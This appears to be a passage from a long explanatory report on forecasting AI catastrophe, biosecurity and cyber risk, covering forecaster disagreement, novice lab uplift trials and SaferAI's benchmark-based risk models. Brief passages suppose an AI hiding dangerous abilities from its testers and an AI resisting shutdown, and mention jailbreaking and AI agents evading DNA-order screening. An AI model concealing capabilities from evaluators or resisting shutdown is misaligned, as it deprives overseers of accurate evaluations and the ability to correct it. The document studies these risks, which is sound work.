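| Risk if none does | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

The mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a finding. Their disagreement on the logarithmic measure should shrink by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get a reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly, as in the example of Hana and Luis, gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

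Neither figure shows what would happen in each case. If an evaluator finds the abilities, the gap grows by more than 7 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. The gap narrows only if no evaluator finds them by 2030, because several years without such a finding would reassure Yael. Finding a dangerous ability would therefore push this pair further apart, even though a developer might hope it would bring the two camps together.

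Other participants would react very differently. After the announcement of one finding, the estimate of a sceptic called Kim would rise from 0.02% to 5%, and that of another called Gus from 0.5% to 5%. The same announcement would lower the estimate of Ume, a concerned participant, from 60% to 3%, below both sceptics' new estimates. Ume argued that a hostile system clever enough to have these abilities would probably not show them to its testers, so a system that did show them was probably well-intentioned.

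### Disagreement about what happens afterwards

Such a small reduction might mean that the groups disagree mainly about what happens once AI has dangerous abilities. Blake and Yael fit this explanation. If the three abilities marked the danger threshold T exactly, a finding would raise F to 1 for both of them. Their forecasts would then be estimates of p, the chance of catastrophe beyond the threshold, which would be 30.5% for Yael and 0.22% for Blake. But Blake may also think that T is far above these abilities, and then a low F would explain some of the difference.

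Another sceptic, James, gave reasons that fit both possibilities. He wrote that the abilities might be present "but only barely", and that the AI might be unable to improve itself, which suggests a higher threshold. He also expected people to strengthen their safeguards after a finding, which lowers p.

The forecasts for 2100 also support this explanation. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Sceptics argued that the remaining few per cent of tasks could matter a great deal, that robots would lag behind, and that killing everyone is extremely difficult. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would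 develop such AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.02%.

Timing accounts for much of the gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters. The organisers took up a participant's suggestion to ask about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

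| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. A sceptic can therefore share much of the concerned group's fear and still give a tiny probability for this century.

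Sceptics also tended to list the steps that must all happen for humanity to die out, as Demski did in 2012, while the concerned group tended to list the steps that must all happen for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in either list gives a low number, so each group could regard the opposite outcome as the default. One reader of the institute's summary thought that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

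A longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, tested the explanation more directly. Most participants would take such growth as a sign of extremely powerful AI. If it happened, the median risk estimate would be 26% in the concerned group and 0.5% among the sceptics. Even within a group, forecasters disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. Of all 22, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as proof of dangerous power. Others took it as proof that people could control the AI, partly because the rules excluded output from AI outside human control.

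### Weak instruments

The other explanation is that questions about the next few years measure beliefs about a whole century poorly. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict herself if she gave more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1% or higher, because her average future estimate would then be above 0.1%. And the concerned group can't learn much by 2030 about dangers that may come decades later.

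The answers were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37%, well above their usual figure. After about an hour on an almost identical question, it was 17%, so the event now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The group's median probability that an evaluator would find the three abilities also fell, from 40% in the short version to 25% in the long one.

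The forecasters may also have pictured different events, as Kruel's interviewees pictured different machines. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster might imagine an AI that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory test that barely meets the question's criteria.

Participants also did not always predict their own reactions well. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of growing attention from politicians. Each group had only 11 people, so chance strongly affected which questions ranked highest. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew the groups from the same participants, the order of many questions changed between draws.

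It is also unclear whether 5% is a poor result, because nobody had applied these measures to AI forecasts before. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each participant's own best question with an infallible oracle that reveals whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The best question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median sceptic. Those figures are respectable for questions people can answer by 2030, but one person's best question was often of little use to another.

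The evidence that forecasters disagree about what would follow a finding is stronger for pairs like Blake and Yael, whose forecasts would stay 30 points apart even after one. For the groups as a whole, it remains possible that better questions would account for much more of the disagreement. The study also collected no forecasts for combinations of events. A sceptic who would stay below 1% after any one event might go far higher if an evaluator found all three abilities and an AI then caused a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

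## Biosecurity experts estimate how AI test results would raise epidemic risk

Forecasters are more likely to picture the same AI if the question names a test the AI has passed. This approach suits biosecurity because researchers already test large language models on biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached particular levels of performance.

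The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity researchers from think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

### From 0.3% to 1.5% a year

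The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios about what AI could do in the first quarter of 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% in that scenario. Some of the other scenarios raised the estimate by about as much. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

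Both figures are annual risks. If the risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be 3% at 0.3% a year and 14% at 1.5% a year. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

The baseline of 0.3% already allows for some chance that AI matches the virologists. Let q be an expert's probability that it does so by early 2026, and r her estimate of the risk if it doesn't. If she gave exactly the median answers, then

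0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q is at most 20%. If she thinks q is 5%, r is about 0.24%, and three-quarters of her baseline comes from futures in which AI has not matched the virologists. The 1.5% covers both the AI that passes the test and its successors, which would have at least 21 months to improve before 2028 began.

The medians hide large disagreements. The error bars on the institute's chart show how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how far apart the experts were. A later survey gives a better idea of the spread. In it, 77 people estimated the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold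 range. If the forecaster at the bottom of that range multiplied her estimate by five, it would be only 0.025%, still far below the median forecaster's original estimate.

### What safeguards would change

The experts also estimated the epidemic risk if AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies prevented "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and that the law required firms selling made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

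So the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. In the earlier notation, they lowered p and left T unchanged. A regulator who tolerates a risk of 0.5% a year could accept this AI with both safeguards but not without them.

The forecast depends on the safeguards existing and working about as well as the experts imagined. Screening may work less well than that. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included evading screening.

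It is also odd that the median was lower for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%) than for AI that does well on a written test (1.5%), since the first seems much closer to an actual epidemic. With only 46 experts, the difference may be noise, and a virus made by non-experts might not spread widely. But some experts may also have treated a high score as a sign that AI could do many other things. In that case, the 1.5% estimate would apply only if the AI had those other abilities.

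### AI had already passed the test

Most experts expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how virologists and current models performed. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second level from the scenarios, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

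Shah and colleagues' approach would suggest timing safeguards by the median forecast. A developer that did so would have scheduled them at least five years too late.

It is less clear what the experts should have concluded about the risk. The condition they had been asked to imagine for early 2026 was met a year early, so an expert who took her own answers literally should have raised her estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But she gave the 1.5% estimate when she didn't expect an AI system to reach the score until the 2030s. She may have pictured a 2030s system that could watch a beginner at work and correct each mistake. If o3 could get the same score without being able to do that, her 1.5% estimate doesn't apply to it.

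A threshold that AI has passed can't give advance warning. People can replace it with a harder test, though AI may unexpectedly pass that one too. Or they can check whether the danger they expected at that score has appeared, which requires evidence other than test scores.

### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, collected some of that evidence in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

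Each participant worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Three "core" tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus was a safer kind that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

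| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the bottom row, depends on very few people. Five participants in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, it would have done better than the internet group.

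When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Success was much rarer than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Because of this, after seeing the results, they built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. So AI could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even if they didn't finish it.

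The results also show that multiplying probabilities, as Demski did in 2012, can be misleading. People who succeeded at one core task were much more likely to succeed at the others, partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. Active Site describes success on all three core tasks as the product of the success rates for each, but multiplying the rates in the table gives about 1% without AI and 2% with it, far below the actual rates.

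### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

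The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Forecasters had expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory and how well beginners would do without it. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn.

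Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. None of their comparisons between one group and the others was statistically significant by the usual standard. When they repeatedly redrew the samples, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so there is a fair chance that other forecasters would have produced a different order. This was also a single trial with a disappointing outcome, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have looked skilful.

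Which group forecast better also depends on whether one compares the success rates themselves or the increase from AI. Going by the group medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues' fitted model estimates an increase of about a third for the core tasks. The virologists may therefore have misjudged beginners badly but predicted the effect of AI more accurately. The trial can't settle this, because the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35 times the success rate without AI, which includes both forecasts.

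### How far the risk estimates moved

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This was a small response to a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but it may have been reasonable. Parry and colleagues counted accidental as well as deliberate releases as "human-caused", and a leak from a professional laboratory does not depend on whether a chatbot can teach a beginner. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecast was about 2028. The forecasters saw one another's answers along with the results, so some may have changed their estimates because of what others thought.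 Their answers were noticeably closer together the second time.

The institute also asked the experts to estimate the risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and found a larger effect. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double their earlier estimate of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did.

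These answers are three points on a risk curve, with success in the trial as the measure of capability. They lie close to a straight line:

risk = 0.2% + 0.02% × (percentage of novices who succeed)

The line passes exactly through the first two points and gives 1.2% for the third. On this reading, a risk of 0.2% does not depend on novices, and only the other 0.1% grows with their success rate, so multiplying that rate by five only about doubles the total risk.

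The median line looks like a slope, but individual forecasters could still believe in cliffs at different success rates.

The 2025 study provides a rough check. Its median expert estimated the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which is close to 1.3%. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies involved different samples and somewhat different tasks, but it may be a coincidence.

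Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when forecasters were asked to suppose that 25% succeeded in the repeat trial, the estimate was 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, and the assumed rate for the internet group was lower in the second case. Still, it seems likely that many forecasters had not based their original risk estimate on what they expected novices to achieve. Asking them to suppose a particular result may have made them connect the two for the first time.

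### From a tolerable risk to a trial result

A regulator could use a curve like this to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. If she tolerates a risk of 0.5% a year, the curve gives a success rate of 15%, so she could require stronger safeguards once a trial found that 15% of novices succeed with AI. Cybersecurity researchers have tried something similar with a whole benchmark.

A trial of this size would give her only a rough answer. Suppose 12 of 77 people succeed, or about 16%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 25%, which corresponds to risks from 0.4% to 0.7%. So she might have crossed her limit some time ago or still be well short of it. This range accounts for sampling error but not for the much larger disagreements between forecasters.

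Forecasters generally don't expect the AI group's success rate to reach 15% soon. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2030 ran from 8% to 15%. These forecasts may be right, but many experts had also wrongly predicted that AI wouldn't pass the virology test until the 2030s.

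### Why the score came first

By spring 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's organisers. In the trial that summer, novices who could use o3 and other leading models did no better on the main measure than novices who couldn't.

One possible reason is that the tests don't resemble how a beginner uses AI. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Participants seem to have experienced some of these problems, since those with AI came to think it less helpful over the eight weeks. Those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from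 a video than from text.

Another possible reason is that participants used the models poorly. The models could have examined photographs of their experiments, yet four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used AI more heavily, or who uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might have helped less than one would expect.

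The trial's results don't fit very well with the simpler lesson many people drew from it, that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain only through practice. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which is delicate manual work, but it did not help people finish assembling DNA, which begins with choices they can make entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked into this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that only 29 members of the AI group had chosen both the right pieces of DNA and the right method for the DNA task, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed it. The original analysis had counted 56 members as asking for the right materials, so a lack of hands-on skill had seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several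 pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people who asked for materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect even if beginners are no more skilful.

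Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on people's inexperience for protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any AI. But only 6.6% managed all three core tasks, even though they were given all the materials and equipment.

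These findings make it possible to reconcile the 2025 forecasts with the trial. Imagine an expert, Nadia, who put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. She thought that an AI with such a score had a 50% chance of giving beginners substantial help in the laboratory. She put the risk at 2.75% with that help and at 0.25% without it. After the trial, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI with this score gives such help, so her risk falls to

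0.1 × 2.75% + 0.9 × 0.25% = 0.5%

Nadia has learned that the score is weaker evidence of practical help than she thought, but she still believes such help would be as dangerous as she did before. If she had expected both to arrive in 2031, she was wrong about the score but could still be right about the help.

A low score is useful even if a high one is hard to interpret. The METR post explains that AI companies used to rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer rely on this argument, but the high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous either.

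### Uplift trials up to late 2026

Trials can fill the gap only if they keep up with the models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Companies released four leading models while it was in progress. The METR post suggests running such trials about every six months to check what test scores mean in practice. Until the next result, a company could keep relying on quick tests, as long as it can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

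Most uplift studies since then have not involved laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, whereas the estimate from Active Site's trial was 1.4 times for a typical laboratory task. The studies used different tasks, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits the view that AI helps much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. The same seems to be true for professional scientists. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a survey of the evidence by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

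Written attack plans are even further removed from laboratory skill. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans with or without an unreleased model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers had decided in advance to count an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale. By that rule, the model gave no material uplift in biology. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings were a kind of forecast, and the virologists' predictions for Active Site's trial suggest that experts can badly overrate what beginners would manage.

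The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the size of the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a study in which ten novices planned a piece of virus work with Reflection's Beam model and ten did so with Kimi K3, which was already available. The company wanted to know how much risk Beam would add when people could already use Kimi K3. Twenty people were too few for a statistically significant result, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

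Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raised novices' success rate by 10% over the previous model, every developer could truthfully report a small effect, yet novices using the tenth model would succeed 2.6 times as often as at the start. A comparison with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial, would measure the whole increase.

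## Cybersecurity experts estimate attack success from benchmark results

Unlike laboratory trials, benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model. But someone still has to judge how much harm people could do with help from a model that gets a given score.

In a pilot study from March 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked cybersecurity experts to give that judgement as probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

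### One step of an attack

The experts considered an invented criminal group that attacks a large American company. The group has to get into the company's systems, create and install malicious software, and then use it to steal or extort money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would manage the middle step. They had to assume that it had already got in and had full use of an AI model without safeguards. SaferAI gave them a baseline of 25% for the chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

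SaferAI described the AI's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle is listed with the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. SaferAI picked five puzzles related to the step in question, with times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. The experts assumed in turn that each puzzle was the hardest the AI could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that AI.

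The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle:

1. Investigate: each expert read a description of the puzzle and wrote down a probability and a short reason (7.5 minutes).
2. Discuss: the experts looked at one another's answers and talked about them with a moderator (5 minutes).
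3. Estimate: each expert gave a final probability (2.5 minutes).
4. Aggregate: SaferAI combined the final answers mathematically after the workshop.

The protocol has the experts discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and think critically, but it does not ask them to agree. A group that has to agree may settle on a number that few of its members believe, and the organisers then can't tell how far apart the members were. The discussion can correct misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, when everyone else was between 25% and 29%.

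### Five people and two opinions

SaferAI invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, two of them then couldn't attend, and another two left after the first hour. Seven people gave complete sets of estimates, but SaferAI excluded two experts' answers because they had misread the question. The results for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from only five people.

The experts worked in two groups so that everyone would get a chance to speak. The table shows the averages of their final answers, calculated from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

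| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The leading models of the time could reliably solve most puzzles that had taken people up to about half an hour. SaferAI concluded that such models raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range goes slightly beyond what the experts considered, because four of Cybench's puzzles took people longer than 330 minutes, including one that took 24 hours.

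The overall average for the hardest puzzle was 58%, but nobody's answer was close to that. The three people in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both answered 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that a competition puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, whereas a real attack involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to get good work out of an AI model. Biosecurity experts faced the same difficulty with the virology test.

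The discussions also seem to have brought participants' answers somewhat closer together, although the protocol did not ask them to agree. Group A's first answers for the 244-minute puzzle ranged from 40% to 60%, and its final answers from 55% to 60%. The five final answers should therefore be treated as closer to two independent opinions than to five. If everyone had been in one group, they might have converged on a single figure, and the disagreement would have been much harder to see.

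Other problems affected both groups. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. They also wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Without this information, they made different assumptions.

One expert gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute puzzle (40%) than for the 42-minute one (45%), explaining that the longer puzzle was more tedious than creative. That may well be true of the puzzles, but an AI whose limit is the 123-minute puzzle should also be able to solve the 42-minute one, so the criminals should be at least as likely to succeed with it. A team's solving time is only a rough measure of the ability a puzzle requires.

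### Where to draw a line on the curve

SaferAI used a Bayesian method to fit a risk curve to the experts' answers. The method starts with a wide range of possible curves and weights each one by how well it matches the answers. Answers on which the experts disagree count for less. A computer then draws a large sample of curves in proportion to their weights. The middle of the sample gives the final curve, and its spread gives a band of uncertainty, which here was widest at the difficult end. Murray and colleagues meant the curve to show the general trend, not an exact probability for each solving time.

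The curve rises without an obvious threshold. The closest thing to one is several experts' view that the two hardest puzzles were on a different level from the rest. But group B's average rose by only 8 percentage points between the 123-minute puzzle and the 330-minute one.

Suppose a regulator decides that the criminals' chance at this step must stay below 50%. If she joins the averages in the table with straight lines, the capability threshold is about 260 minutes for all the experts together and about 190 minutes for group A. Group B has no threshold because its average never reaches 50%. Even with this limit, she can't say which AI is too capable until she decides which experts to believe about the puzzles.

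### From one step to a year's damage

A criminal group's chance at one step doesn't show how much harm to expect. SaferAI therefore makes the step part of a larger calculation:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Experts estimate each chance assuming the previous step has succeeded, which avoids one of the mistakes in Demski's 2012 calculation. The models can also allow for alternative routes. If attackers can try two independent ways in, with chances of 20% and 30%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

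The numbers in the following example are invented, apart from the baseline of 25%.

| | No AI | AI helps with one step | AI helps with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Chance of creating and installing malicious software | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of using it successfully | 50% | 50% | 60% |
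| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $100 million | $249 million |

Doubling the chance at one step doubles the damage. In the last column, the other five factors also rise by a fifth each. None of those increases would look alarming by itself, but together they multiply the damage by another 2.5. An evaluation that measures one ability at a time could easily miss their combined effect.

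The total depends on which of the pilot's two groups provides the estimate. If AI helps only with the malicious software, group A's estimate of 72% for the hardest puzzle gives a total of $144 million a year, while group B's 38% gives $76 million. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would therefore restrict the model based on group A's estimate but allow it based on group B's.

### Nine scenarios

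In December 2025, SaferAI published a full version of the method and its first results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios. In these scenarios, the attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets range from small firms to large infrastructure.

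SaferAI estimated the damage without AI mostly from data on past attacks, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of figures. To check whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified and justified with false reasons. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, although the researchers tested only one reviewer.

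The human experts then estimated how AI would change one scenario, in which criminals hold a small firm's data to ransom. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine took part. The new procedure addressed several of the pilot's problems. It defined the "hardest" task as one that the AI solves more than nine times in ten, while usually failing at anything harder. The experts worked alone for weeks instead of minutes, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. For each question, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes.

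SaferAI added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The experts' estimates of total damage rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. They may have found real flaws more informative than puzzles, which would fit group B's argument, or the chosen BountyBench tasks may just have covered a wider range of difficulty.

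To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Because each result uses only one expert's answers, two opposing views appear as two clusters of results instead of being averaged into a view that nobody holds.

The ransom scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI, so each expert was asked about 50 such questions in each round. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. At that pace, doing all nine scenarios one after another would have taken almost a year and a half. For the other eight, SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

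SaferAI could compare the model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransom scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, these differences compound, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth. The experts were not always careful, and one gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

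### What the nine models found

With AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose considerably further for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The main source of the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly improved their chances of success or made successful attacks more damaging.

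The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransom attacks on large firms, where AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts' reasons are believable up to a point, since unreliable tools could mislead a skilled attacker or slow her down. But part of the reduction probably comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, SaferAI's formula for the mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

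Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a best guess of $5 million and a range of $1 million to $63 million, which gives a mean of $14 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the best guess to $6 million, with a range of $4 million to $8 million. The mean falls to $6 million, even though the expert thought AI would make a typical attack more damaging. The simulated experts often gave such narrow ranges, even when the baseline range was wide and lopsided.

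The human experts disagreed more about quantities as the AI in the question became more capable, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. In the pilot, disagreement about a probability had grown enormously. The clearer definitions and extra time may have helped prevent this. But this time all the experts had discussed their answers together, so they may also have converged, as each of the pilot's groups did.

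SaferAI advises against basing decisions on any of the exact figures. The models assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't improve their protection. Both assumptions could make the results too high. The models also treat rare, enormous losses crudely, which probably makes the results too low.

### Asking about steps or asking about the total

One reader of SaferAI's summary doubted that the question should be split up. He suggested describing a new model to the experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then account for effects that the formula leaves out. For example, attackers would try more often if attacks became more profitable, and companies would spend more on security once they were losing a lot of money.

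The formula treats its factors as independent, so it can't capture either reaction unless the experts happen to include it in their answers. If AI doubles the chance of success, the damage in the example above is $100 million. If the higher chance also attracts twice as many criminal groups, the damage rises to $200 million. If companies then respond by halving the chance of getting in, it falls back to $100 million.

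SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on elicitation favours splitting a question up. It also worried that experts who answer one broad question often picture different situations. The pilot supports this worry, but narrow questions don't remove the problem, since two of the pilot's experts misread a question about a single step.

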